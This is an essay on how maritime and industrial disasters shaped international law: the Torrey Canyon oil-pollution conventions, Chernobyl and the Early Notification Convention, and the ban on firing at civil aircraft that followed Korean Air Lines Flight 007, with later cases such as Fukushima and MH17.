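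Article I of the *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, or Intervention Convention, allows a coastal state to take necessary measures on the high seas against "grave and imminent danger" from oil to its coastline or related interests. The danger must follow a maritime casualty, such as a stranding, and must be reasonably likely to have "major harmful consequences". Related interests include fisheries, tourist attractions and wildlife, which are roughly what Cornwall stood to lose.

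Other articles restrict how the state uses this power. Except in extreme urgency, it must consult the ship's flag state before acting and notify the owners and anyone else it knows to have an interest. It must keep its measures proportionate to the damage, considering how likely they are to work and how much harm they may do. A state that goes too far must pay compensation for the excess, and the other side can take the dispute to conciliation and then arbitration.

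Under these rules Britain could probably have acted within a day or two of the stranding, because about 90,000 tons of oil were still on board a damaged ship on a reef. But bombing the ship that early might have been disproportionate, because the scientists were not ready to test whether the oil would burn until the Easter weekend. Bombing it after salvage had failed, as the government did, would have been much easier to defend.

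The phrase "grave and imminent danger" is less helpful for a leaking tanker under tow a hundred miles offshore in calm weather, where the danger is grave but perhaps not imminent. States reused the phrase in a 1973 protocol that extended the power to intervene to substances other than oil. Article 221 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea preserves that power and keeps the requirement of major harmful consequences, but it drops both adjectives, so it arguably lets a state act sooner.

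### Strict liability, with a ceiling

The other treaty, printed in the Dutch treaty series as Tractatenblad's *International Convention on civil liability for oil pollution damage* (1970), is usually called the Civil Liability Convention. Article III makes the ship's registered owner strictly liable for pollution damage, so claimants need not prove fault. The owner escapes liability only by proving one of a few exceptions, such as war, an irresistible natural event, sabotage by a third party, or a government's negligence in maintaining lights and other navigational aids. It therefore no longer matters who employed the crew, and claimants may not sue the owner's servants or agents.

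Southport would have won under this rule. Patrick Devlin, the judge who rejected the town's claim at trial, had remarked that Parliament could pass a law if it thought the public needed more protection. After the *Torrey Canyon*, Lord Devlin, as he had become, chaired the committee that worked on a draft convention for the Comité Maritime International (CMI), an association of maritime lawyers. Devlin and a colleague wrote the first version in Devlin's kitchen, according to an account that Rares quotes.

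Some of the CMI's national associations strongly resisted strict liability, which they considered "foreign to the law of the sea". They argued that carrying oil did not create the kind of exceptional danger that justified special rules for nuclear damage. The wreck was weak evidence against them, since claimants could probably have proved negligence. Cases like Southport's and spills on the high seas were better evidence for strict liability. A speaker at the IOPC Funds' *Special Session to Commemorate the 1971 Fund* (2018) recalled that after a spill on the high seas, claimants might not even be able to identify who was responsible.

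Another clause, which fits the events off Cornwall more closely, defines "pollution damage" to include the cost of reasonable measures that anyone takes after an incident to prevent or reduce pollution, and any further damage those measures cause. An owner could therefore no longer avoid paying by blaming the damage on reasonable efforts to burn the oil or treat it with detergents. The 1972 Space Liability Convention has no such clause, so Canada had to argue that the cost of searching for pieces of Cosmos 954 counted as damage.

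In return, owners kept a ceiling on what they might have to pay. Article V sets it at 2,000 gold francs per ton of the ship's tonnage, up to 210 million francs. The ceiling does not apply if the incident resulted from the owner's own "actual fault or privity", which would not normally include a mistake by the master. At the official gold price and exchange rate of 1969, the ceiling for the *Torrey Canyon* comes to between £2.7 million and £3.4 million, depending on how much engine-room space counts towards its tonnage. That is well above the old limit of £1.75 million, but about what the two governments settled for and less than half of what they had sought.

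A right to compensation is worth little if the owner's only asset has sunk. Article VII therefore requires owners of ships carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo to have insurance up to the limit of liability, and claimants may sue the insurer directly. If an owner deposits the full sum with a court, the courts of other member states must in return release any of its ships that claimants have arrested, a rule that would have prevented the second arrest of the *Lake Palourde*.

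The 1969 liability ceiling was too low for a very large spill, so a second treaty in 1971 created an international fund, financed by the oil industry, to pay claimants what they could not recover from the shipowner. The preamble to the *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation* says that "oil cargo interests" should bear part of the cost.

### A treaty for laden tankers

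The Civil Liability Convention defines a "ship" as a seagoing vessel or craft "actually carrying oil in bulk as cargo". If the *Torrey Canyon* had hit the same reef on its way back to Kuwait with empty cargo tanks, the Convention would not have covered its leaked fuel. "Oil" includes the fuel of a laden tanker but not that of a container ship, even though a container ship can carry thousands of tons of fuel. The definition of "oil" goes beyond the facts of the wreck in one respect, by including whale oil.

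The Intervention Convention applies to seagoing vessels of any type, but only to pollution by crude, fuel, diesel and lubricating oil. Under the treaty, a coastal state could act against a stranded freighter leaking fuel but not against a ship leaking acid.

The later treaties filled these gaps at very different speeds:

| What the 1969 treaties left out | Later treaty | Adopted | In force | Years from the wreck to entry into force |
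|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention against substances other than oil | 1973 Protocol | 1973 | 1983 | 16 |
| Compensation for spills from empty tankers with oil residues | 1992 Protocol | 1992 | 1996 | 29 |
| Compensation for fuel spills from other ships | Bunkers Convention | 2001 | 2008 | 41 |
| Compensation for other hazardous cargoes | HNS Convention, revised in 2010 | 1996 | Due in 2027 | 60 |

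The HNS (hazardous and noxious substances) Convention covers cargoes such as chemicals. It never entered into force in its 1996 form, and states revised it in 2010. To enter into force, the revised version needed at least twelve states that together received 40 million tonnes of the relevant cargo a year, including four with large merchant fleets. According to IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026), states met these conditions on 29 May 2026, so the treaty will take effect on 29 November 2027. The treaty's official website, HNS Convention (2026), listed thirteen member states at the end of June.

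Money explains these delays better than a failure to think of other cargoes. In April 1967 Jenkins told the Commons that IMCO would be asked to consider ships carrying "oil and other noxious and potentially dangerous substances". Within six years states extended the power to intervene to other substances, a change that required no industry to pay into a fund. The HNS Convention requires payments from companies that receive many different kinds of cargo, and governments first have to identify those companies.

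### From event to law

The tanker wreck is a good example of what the political scientist John Kingdon, in 1984, called a focusing event. In his account of American policymaking, the problems competing for attention, the solutions people are promoting and the political mood develop largely separately. A law becomes possible when someone connects all three during a brief window of opportunity. A disaster can open that window by pushing a problem to the top of the agenda.

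Thomas Birkland later made the idea narrow enough to test. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) sets out his definition of an event that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or shows that harm is possible, affects a definable place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much influence one will have.

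Each step from the wreck to new law happened quickly. The slick drew national attention within days. Britain then told IMCO that international law had a gap because it neglected countries that had no interest in a ship or its cargo but had a coast it might pollute. The lawyers proposed a solution, and IMCO provided a forum for negotiating it. Speed matters because the chance to agree a treaty usually passes when the public and the media lose interest.

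Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in the United States. Attention in Congress depended on an event's damage and news coverage, and on who mobilised to talk about it. His lecture slides, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, illustrate this with testimony to Congress. When witnesses on earthquakes were not discussing a particular one, they talked mostly about the national programme for reducing earthquake risk. Hurricane witnesses talked mostly about disaster relief, whether or not they were discussing a particular hurricane. Earthquakes had an organised group of experts with a policy to promote between disasters, which hurricanes largely lacked.

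A single oil spill can have a large effect on the law when a proposal is already waiting. The *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska in 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Nuclear power, by contrast, already had many organised supporters and opponents. Each side could use an accident to argue for what it had wanted before, so more attention did not bring them closer to agreement.

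This evidence applies only partly to international law, because Congress can outvote a reluctant minority, whereas a treaty binds only the states that join it. Birkland's caution about "potential" events should therefore apply even more strongly to treaties. DeLeo and colleagues also report that single events tend not to open policy windows by themselves, and that experience with a problem usually has to accumulate first. The *Torrey Canyon* partly fits this pattern. A few months before the wreck, according to Joseph, the *Tokyo Maru*, now almost forgotten, had released a great deal of oil off Britain. Members of Parliament raised oil pollution on 6 February 1967, and the government refused to help coastal councils pay for defences against it.

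### Disasters without a treaty

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water, and part of its core melted. Little radiation escaped. The accident met every part of Birkland's definition and changed nuclear regulation in the United States, but it produced no treaty. States adopted conventions on notification and assistance only in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster.

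Bhopal suggests that a terrible disaster does not necessarily produce a strong treaty. On the night of 2 December 1984, toxic gas escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the business that ran the plant. India sued in New York, an American judge sent the case to India, and the company settled for $470 million in 1989. In 1993 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents, but it did not create a compensation system, and few states have joined it.

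A study that starts from existing treaties and traces them back to disasters will miss both cases. Every example in it will include a disaster, so it can't show whether disasters usually or only occasionally lead to treaties. It will also tend to overstate the importance of severity. The only death in the accounts of the *Torrey Canyon* is that of the salvage captain, while Bhopal was one of the worst industrial accidents in history.

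One clear difference between the cases is where the victims lived. Oil from a Liberian-flagged ship with a Bermudian owner polluted Britain and France, and neither country could solve the problem by changing its own law. The people harmed or threatened at Bhopal and Three Mile Island mostly lived in the country that regulated the plant. Bhopal did raise the international question of when a parent company should answer for a foreign subsidiary. But the states where such parent companies were based had no victims of their own, so they had little reason to negotiate.

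Britain could also take its complaint to an organisation that already dealt with shipping and that set up a legal committee within months. No equivalent body had authority over chemical plants in general. Having a forum is not enough to produce a treaty, though. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed for more than twenty years when the reactor at Three Mile Island failed, and no treaty followed that accident.

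The drafters in 1967 also had a model. Treaties of the early 1960s on nuclear liability already combined strict liability, a ceiling on that liability and compulsory insurance, which is why the CMI's objectors were so keen to distinguish oil from nuclear damage. Lawyers who knew the subject could adapt that model for tankers while people still remembered the oiled beaches. After Bhopal, states had no similar text on the liability of parent companies ready to adopt.

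The shipping industry's interests may have mattered most. Owners did not want strict liability, but their ships called at ports worldwide, and the arrests in Singapore and Rotterdam showed what could happen without common rules. A uniform treaty gave them a predictable maximum cost and protection from repeated arrests. By June 1967, according to Hansard (1967), the British government was discussing many of the legal and technical questions with the shipping and oil industries. A chemical company with a plant in one country gains much less from a uniform rule and might prefer the local courts.

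Because these conditions were chosen to explain three cases, they need testing on a fourth. The 1986 fire at the Sandoz warehouse in Switzerland polluted the Rhine and harmed countries downstream. European states had a forum in the UN Economic Commission for Europe, where they adopted a convention in 1992 on the cross-border effects of industrial accidents. It requires states to prevent accidents, prepare for them and warn their neighbours. A 2003 protocol would have made the operators of dangerous plants strictly liable for cross-border damage, with limits and compulsory insurance much like those for tankers, but it has never entered into force. Cross-border victims and a forum were enough to produce duties for governments, but not to bring into force a liability rule from which the industry had little to gain.

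## Chernobyl and the duty to notify

After the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine, states took five months to adopt a treaty requiring them to warn one another of nuclear accidents. The oil treaties that followed the *Torrey Canyon* had taken more than two and a half years. The 1986 negotiators worked fast largely because experts had already written most of the wording. They also kept the experts' main open-ended term, "radiological safety significance", without defining it.

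### From the explosion to the treaty

Reactor 4 exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next afternoon but told no foreign government. On Monday morning, contamination on a worker's shoes set off a radiation alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The Swedes first suspected a leak at their own plant. When they found none and other stations reported a similar rise in radiation, they used wind data to trace the source to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. At about nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, Soviet television news announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl.

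No general treaty required the Soviet Union to warn anyone, but customary international law arguably did, since the International Court of Justice had held Albania responsible in the Corfu Channel case for failing to warn ships of a danger it knew about. In the negotiations that followed Chernobyl, Australia's expert argued that a duty to notify already existed in customary environmental law.

On 21 May the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) asked for two draft treaties, one on notification and one on emergency assistance. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August and agreed on both texts, according to the drafting record in the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The IAEA's members adopted them on 26 September. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident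 entered into force on 27 October, and the Soviet Union ratified it in December.

### The text on the shelf

Governments had been discussing nuclear emergencies for more than twenty years before Chernobyl. *Intercambio de información y ayuda mutua en casos de emergencia*, by the IAEA officials Collins, Emmerson and Ha-Vinh, lists a Nordic assistance agreement of 1963, model agreements that the IAEA circulated in 1967, and bilateral agreements between European neighbours from 1977. The United States proposed international arrangements in 1981, two years after the accident at Three Mile Island.

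In May 1984 a group of experts from 19 states, including the Soviet Union, worked out when one country should tell another about an accident. The IAEA published their non-binding advice the following January as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985). Collins and colleagues explain that officials tended to regard such guidance as good to have but unlikely to be needed, and left it unused.

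The board told the negotiators of 1986 to take these guidelines into account, and they followed them closely:

| | 1985 guidelines | 1986 Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Advice | Binding on parties |
| States to be warned | Neighbours that have made an arrangement | Any state that is or may be physically affected |
| Release | Potential or actual | Likely or actual |
| Border | "might transcend or has transcended an international boundary" | "has resulted or may result in an international transboundary release" |
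| Seriousness | "could be of radiological safety significance" | The same words, plus "for another State" |

The two texts also list similar information that a state must send: the nature and time of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather, monitoring results and any protective measures outside the plant.

The IAEA's staff saved more time by preparing working drafts before the experts arrived. The negotiators also made it very easy for the Convention to enter into force. Only three states had to accept it, and they could do so by signature alone. Three did so on the day it was adopted. Argentina's expert called the requirement of only three states a worrying sign of the interests behind the text.

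The negotiators also left out the subjects most likely to cause delay. Iran wanted the notification treaty to mention advance planning for emergencies, a large part of the 1985 guidelines, but withdrew the proposal when the United States objected. Several delegations regretted that neither text dealt with liability. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1988) records that in June 1988 the board still could not agree even on setting up a working group on international liability for nuclear damage. If the negotiators had insisted on settling liability, as the drafters of the oil treaties did, they would probably not have finished in four weeks.

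### What makes an accident notifiable

The duty to notify applies only to an accident that meets all four elements of Article 1 of the treaty, printed in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

1. **A listed facility or activity.** The accident must involve a facility or activity of a party, or of people or companies under its jurisdiction or control. The list covers any reactor "wherever located", fuel-cycle and waste facilities, and the transport and storage of nuclear fuel or waste. It also covers radioisotopes (radioactive forms of elements) in agriculture, industry, medicine and related research, and in power sources for space objects. A reactor on a submarine or a satellite like Cosmos 954 therefore counts. The text does not define "accident", but Australia's expert understood it to include sabotage and terrorist attacks.
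2. **A release of radioactive material that has occurred or is likely.** A state whose reactor is losing its cooling water may have to give warning before anything escapes.
3. **An actual or possible release across a border.** The Australian expert saw no common understanding of "transboundary" and expected later practice to supply one.
4. **Possible "radiological safety significance" for another state.** The Convention gives no dose of radiation, no concentration in air and no quantity released above which an accident is significant.

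If all four are present, Article 2 requires the state to notify the IAEA and the states that may be affected "forthwith", and to send the more detailed information "promptly".

The experts knew the fourth element was vague. Switzerland's expert pointed out that European governments had just interpreted the same international radiation limits in very different ways after Chernobyl. He wanted the IAEA and the World Health Organization to define the term. Canada, Portugal and Austria also wanted it clarified. The Dutch expert also warned that the state where the accident happened would be the first to judge both what was significant and how likely the accident was to affect anyone else.

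Austria, Italy and Switzerland had proposed that the duty to notify also apply whenever an accident led a state to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Those measures would have triggered the duty without any need to predict effects in other countries. At Chernobyl, the evacuation of Pripyat would have triggered it on 27 April, the day before the alarm at Forsmark. The proposal failed. The Dutch expert thought the final text implied much the same thing, but a state that wanted to stay silent could easily disagree.

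Chernobyl would easily meet the adopted definition, because a reactor was burning in the open air and the Soviet government could hardly have ruled out serious effects abroad. An accident that releases a small amount of material near a border is much harder to classify. The neighbour might consider any contamination of milk significant, while the state where the accident happened might compare the expected dose with natural background radiation and see no reason to notify anyone. Article 11 allows unresolved disputes to go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but it lets a state opt out of both when it joins.

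A reasonable argument for leaving out a numerical threshold is that a state could use it as an excuse to wait for measurements, since in the first hours nobody may know how much material has escaped or where the wind will take it. The 1985 experts had also advised states to consider "a spectrum of accidents" instead of a single reference accident when setting a threshold. The Convention is more flexible without a fixed number, but other states have little basis for contesting a decision not to notify.

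### Why weapons accidents are voluntary

The hardest argument in Vienna was over whether the treaty should cover nuclear weapons. Argentina, France, Greece, India, Iran, Japan and Spain proposed covering every nuclear accident that could be significant for other countries. Until the day before the final meeting, the American expert had instructions to oppose including weapons activities, even implicitly, on national security grounds. He also argued that weapons accidents were not a large enough public health hazard to justify detailed obligations. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have virtually nothing to report.

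The compromise was Article 3, under which states "may notify" others of nuclear accidents that Article 1 does not cover. Article 3 does not mention weapons. Japan's expert hoped states would treat it as a legal obligation, but the word "may" does not create one. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China told the meeting they were willing to give notice of weapons accidents with effects abroad, and the chairman appealed to the nuclear powers to confirm this publicly. France supported mandatory coverage of all accidents but maintained that a state could withhold information that endangered its security.

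Some governments tried again to make notification of all serious accidents mandatory. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1987) reports that the agency's board concluded in February 1987 that this was essentially a matter for member states. Article 1 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers military reactors as well as civilian ones, however, which limits the range of accidents that states may choose whether to report.

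### Fukushima, a ruthenium cloud and Nyonoksa

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. Japan kept the IAEA informed, but according to IAEA (2011) it did so under Article 3 of the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, under which notification is voluntary.

That is surprising for the worst reactor accident since Chernobyl. The plant was on the list, a large release took place, and instruments on other continents soon detected traces of it. The only doubt was whether the release could be significant for another state. The doses outside Japan turned out to be very small, but Article 1 covers what may happen, and in the first days nobody could confidently exclude a much larger release or a change of wind towards Korea or Russia. The mandatory duty therefore probably applied at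 that stage. Whether or not this was its reason, using Article 3 let Japan share information without conceding that the accident might harm anyone abroad.

A sharper dispute followed in April, when the operator deliberately discharged about 10,000 tonnes of low-level radioactive water into the sea to make room for water that was more dangerous. South Korea complained that it had received no warning. Japan's government answered that it expected no significant cross-border harm and had not broken international law. It was also arguable whether a planned discharge counted as part of the "accident".

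In late September and early October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioisotope that forms in nuclear fuel. No state had notified anyone of an accident. French experts estimated that the release came from between the Volga and the Urals, and a large group of European scientists later traced it to the Mayak reprocessing complex in Russia. Russia's state nuclear company denied any accident at Mayak, although the national weather service had measured raised levels nearby. A Russian commission suggested that the ruthenium might have come from a satellite that burned up on re-entry.

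Both explanations would satisfy the first element, since the list includes reprocessing plants and radioisotope power sources in space. Monitoring had also shown that the material crossed borders. The duty to notify again depended on whether the release was significant, and European authorities considered the concentrations they measured harmless. The French experts calculated that people within a few kilometres of the source might have needed protection. If Mayak was the source, Russia could argue that the danger ended well inside its territory, but it would first have had to admit that there was a release to assess.

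An explosion on 8 August 2019 at a naval test range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five employees of the state nuclear company. Radiation rose briefly in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. The company said the men had been testing a missile engine with a radioisotope power source. An American official said that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the men were recovering a nuclear-powered cruise missile from the sea.

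The difference matters legally because the list covers reactors "wherever located", including inside a missile. A military radioisotope source is harder to fit in, since the list covers such sources for power only in space objects. Even on the American account, there is no good public evidence of a release that could have been significant in another country, so the mandatory duty probably did not arise. Russia could have notified under Article 3 but is not known to have done so. Shortly after the accident, several Russian stations in the global network that monitors nuclear tests stopped sending data. Russia said that the accident had nothing to do with the test-ban treaty and that supplying the data was voluntary.

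### What Chernobyl added

The experts who wrote the Convention's main open term, "radiological safety significance", met almost two years before the explosion, so Chernobyl cannot be its source. The American expert described the accident's effect in 1986. Recalling his government's earlier proposal, he said the international community had not been ready to adopt such treaties until the last few months. Sceptics who say Chernobyl supplied only the political will are therefore largely right about the definition.

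The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident changed whom a state must warn. For practical purposes, the 1985 guidelines called for notice to neighbouring states when a plant's emergency planning zone extended across the border. Chernobyl was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign country, and the first foreign alarm came from Sweden, which had no land border with the Soviet Union. The Convention has no distance limit and requires notice to any state that may be physically affected. Here its wording most clearly follows the facts of the accident, although a lawyer could have extended the guidelines in the same way without a disaster.

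Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed that emergency measures at home should trigger the duty to notify, which would have matched the events at Pripyat much better than the 1985 wording. The negotiators kept the 1985 wording, which is evidence against claiming a larger influence for Chernobyl. Italy's expert would not accept it and reserved his government's position, but most of the others went along with it, including several who had complained that it was vague.

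Chernobyl may still have become the model for a notifiable accident. It was so large that nobody could seriously deny its significance for other countries, and a smaller release can look like a domestic matter by comparison. Japan's use of the voluntary clause fits this explanation. But governments also have ordinary reasons to avoid admitting that an accident might harm other countries, and the text allows them to avoid it whether or not they have Chernobyl in mind.

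## Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and the ban on shooting at airliners

On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. Eight months later the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, unanimously added a ban on using weapons against civil aircraft to the Chicago Convention. The ban looks much clearer than the phrase "radiological safety significance" in the Chernobyl treaty, but its drafters were thinking of a lost airliner in peacetime. Most of the hard cases since then have involved war, mistaken identity or an aircraft that someone had good reason to suspect.

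### Earlier shootdowns

The Chicago Convention, as adopted in 1944, contained very little on what states could do to a civil aircraft that entered their airspace without permission. It required states to have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when issuing rules for their military aircraft. Non-binding ICAO guidance also advised interceptors not to fire. Many lawyers thought a state had to warn an intruder and give it a chance to land, but this did not settle what the state could do if the pilot ignored the warning.

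In July 1955 Bulgarian fighters shot down El Al Flight 402, an Israeli airliner that had strayed across the border on its way to Tel Aviv, killing 58 people. Papp (2016) describes this as one of the first major well-documented uses of armed force against a civil flight. Bulgaria admitted that its pilots had been hasty and promised compensation, then retreated from the promise. Israel sued, but in 1959 the ICJ held that it had no jurisdiction, so it never ruled on what the law allowed. Amending the Chicago Convention would have achieved little at the time, because neither Bulgaria nor the Soviet Union had joined it.

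In February 1973 Israeli fighters shot down a Libyan Arab Airlines Boeing 727 that had lost its way over the occupied Sinai, killing 108 of the 113 people on board. ICAO's governing Council condemned Israel that June for violating the principles of the existing Convention. No new rule followed, perhaps partly because governments that thought the law already prohibited such attacks had less reason to change it. ICAO was also busy with hijacking that year.

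The closest precedent is a much less famous incident from April 1978, when a Soviet fighter fired on another Korean Air Lines flight that had strayed over the Soviet Union near Murmansk. Two passengers died, but the pilot landed on a frozen lake and 107 people survived. The airline, the air force and the kind of error were the same as in 1983, yet the incident did not produce a treaty.

### The loss of Flight 007

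Flight 007 left New York for Seoul and refuelled in Anchorage. It soon drifted north of its route and flew over the Kamchatka peninsula and then the island of Sakhalin. It was about to leave Soviet airspace again when a Su-15 fighter hit it with missiles.

The Soviet government first claimed that an intruder had flown on towards the Sea of Japan. It admitted the shootdown on 6 September, after the United States had released the fighter pilot's radio messages. It said the airliner had been spying for the United States, had flown without lights and had ignored warning shots. President Reagan called the shootdown a crime against humanity, and American officials maintained that the Soviets had known they were attacking an airliner.

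ICAO investigated twice. For the second inquiry, in 1993, it had the flight recorders, which Russia had handed over. It found that the crew had probably left the autopilot on a constant compass heading without noticing. It also found that Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was an American RC-135 reconnaissance plane, one of which had been in the area earlier, without doing everything they could to identify it. The fighter fired its cannon as a warning, but without tracer rounds, so the airliner's crew probably saw nothing. On this evidence, the airliner was not a spy plane like the U-2, but the Soviet commanders may well have believed it was.

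The Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution on 12 September 1983, but it had no veto at ICAO, which it had joined in 1970. The ICAO Council met in special session that month, and the Assembly adopted the new Article 3 bis on 10 May 1984. The death toll was much higher than in 1978 and included a member of the US Congress, which helps explain why states acted this time. The rule was also short, and states gave up nothing by accepting it. Even so, 102 states had to ratify it, and LegaCarta's *Protocol Relating to an Amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation* gives 1 October 1998 as the date it entered into force, more than fourteen years after its adoption.

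### What the article requires

In the first sentence of Article 3 bis, printed in Latvijas Vēstnesis' *Protocol relating to an amendment to the Convention on International Civil Aviation*, the parties "recognize" that every state "must refrain" from using weapons "against civil aircraft in flight". A state that intercepts a civil aircraft must not endanger it or the people on board. The next sentence preserves states' rights and obligations under the UN Charter, most relevantly the right of self-defence against an armed attack.

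The other paragraphs cover intruding aircraft. A state may order an aircraft to land if it is flying over the state's territory without permission, or if there are reasonable grounds to conclude that it is being used for purposes inconsistent with the Convention's aims. The aircraft must obey. States must publish their rules on interception and prohibit the misuse of aircraft they register.

This wording closely follows the events over Sakhalin, although the preamble does not mention Flight 007. It also answers the question the older law left open. A state may use "any appropriate means" to make an aircraft land, but only means consistent with the ban on weapons. If the pilot refuses, the state must let the aircraft go unless it has a right under the Charter to use force.

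### Did "recognize" describe the law or change it?

For states that had not ratified the amendment, it matters greatly whether Article 3 bis stated a duty that already existed in custom. Its wording suggests that it did, because the parties "recognize" the duty not to use weapons. They also "recognize" each state's sovereignty over its airspace in Article 1 of the same Convention, and nobody thinks the Convention created that sovereignty. When Article 3 bis imposes a new duty, to publish interception rules, it says instead that each party "agrees" to do so. The duty not to use weapons falls on "every State", not only on the parties, and the preamble says that governments wished to "reaffirm the principle". Governments that had shot down airliners had also usually said it was a mistake or blamed the pilot, and had seldom claimed a right to destroy a plane they knew was full of passengers.

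The counter-argument is that drafters often describe a rule as long established when they want it to be. A 1982 Soviet law let the armed forces use weapons against border violators they could not stop by other means, and the government defended the shootdown as lawful. Many of the earlier protests were complaints that the interceptors had given too little warning or used too much force. Those complaints fit a rule requiring proportionate force at least as well as an outright ban.

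Customary law before 1983 probably forbade a state to fire on a harmless airliner without warning, but it is harder to show that it forbade firing in every case short of self-defence. The unanimous vote of 1984, which included the Soviet Union, is much better evidence that states accepted the stricter duty from then on. In July 1996 the Security Council condemned a shootdown as incompatible with "the rules of customary international law as codified in article 3 bis". Thirteen members voted for that resolution, and China and Russia abstained. The resolution also invoked "elementary considerations of humanity", the phrase the ICJ had used about the Corfu minefield.

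### A warship's mistake

The question of custom mattered in practice because, as Papp notes, one of the deadliest shootdowns came after states had adopted Article 3 bis but before it was in force. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on its way to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter.

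The phrase "against civil aircraft" is hard to apply to this case. The weapon was physically used against an airliner, but the officers who fired it believed they were shooting at a warplane. The article does not specify whether a state must know, or should have known, what its target is, much as the Corfu judgment left "knowingly" undefined. The United States also claimed self-defence, which raises the question of whether the Charter protects a state that reacts to an attack that is not happening.

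In March 1989 the ICAO Council deplored the loss of the airliner and attributed it to errors of identification, without condemning the United States. Iran took the matter to the ICJ. The two governments settled in February 1996, when Washington agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. As with Cosmos 954, the settlement provided money to the victims' side but left the meaning of the open term unresolved.

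A sincere mistake cannot be a complete excuse, because the Soviet Union might then have been excused for shooting down Flight 007. A sensible distinction, though it isn't in the text of Article 3 bis, would depend on how much time the commanders had and what they did to identify the aircraft. Soviet controllers had followed Flight 007 for more than two hours, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had only a few minutes during a battle (though critics argue that the ship's captain had put it in that position).

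### Cessnas, smugglers and hijackers

On 24 February 1996, a Cuban fighter destroyed two small Cessnas and killed the four people in them. The planes belonged to Brothers to the Rescue, an exile group in Miami that had earlier dropped leaflets over Havana. Cuba argued that the aircraft had lost their protection because of repeated violations of its airspace, which raised the question of whether they still counted as "civil". The Convention treats aircraft used in military, customs and police services as state aircraft, and the Cessnas were not used in any of these. If Cuba thought someone was misusing them, the article let it order them to land. ICAO also found that they were outside Cuban airspace when the missiles hit. The Security Council's resolution of July 1996 applied the rule to this incident, even though the aircraft were small propeller planes and their pilots had provoked Cuba.

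Suspected drug flights test how absolute "must refrain" is. Peru and Colombia began shooting at such planes in the 1990s, using American radar and intelligence. In 1994 US government lawyers warned that officials who supplied the information could be committing a crime under American law, so Congress created an exemption. In April 2001 the Peruvian air force fired on a small plane carrying missionaries, which an American surveillance crew had been tracking, and killed a woman and her baby daughter.

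Article 3 bis has no exception for crime, and smuggling is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. Governments with shootdown laws have a better argument when they fire on locally registered planes over their own territory, because the Convention as a whole is about international aviation, although the article does not limit its protection to foreign aircraft. Other states have mostly not objected to these laws, perhaps because few of them have any interest in defending a smuggler's plane, so their silence is weak evidence that they consider the practice lawful. The United States, however, stopped sharing radar data with Honduras in 2014 after Honduras passed such a law.

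The sentence about the Charter is hard to apply to a hijacked airliner used as a missile, as on 11 September 2001. If the hijacking is an armed attack from abroad, a state can rely on self-defence, and with minutes left before impact it could meet even Webster's requirement of "no moment for deliberation". It is much less clear that the Charter helps a state that shoots down its own airliner over its own territory to stop hijackers who are its own citizens. The passengers' rights also limit what a state may do. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to destroy hijacked planes with innocent people on board, because it let the state treat them as mere objects.

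Even the word "weapons" may become harder to interpret. In ATC News' *ICAO statement on the safety and security of international civil aviation*, ICAO lists interference with satellite navigation, along with long-range weapons and drones, among the military technologies that endanger airliners. Jamming that sends a plane off course could be as deadly as a missile, but it is doubtful that jamming counts as using a weapon "against" that plane.

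### MH17 and the wartime exception

On 17 July 2014 a Buk surface-to-air missile hit Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board died, including 80 children. A joint investigation team from five countries concluded that Russia had supplied the launcher. According to The Moscow Times (2025), a Dutch court sentenced three men to life in prison in 2022, and Russia has refused to extradite the two who are Russian.

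According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia over Flight MH17 before the ICAO Council in March 2022. On 12 May 2025 the Council voted that Russia had failed to uphold its obligations. The UK Government's *MH17* reports that a "clear majority" found a breach of Article 3 bis. ICAO (2025) describes this as the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between member states. The Council left reparation for later, according to the Dutch government's *ICAO Council* (2025).

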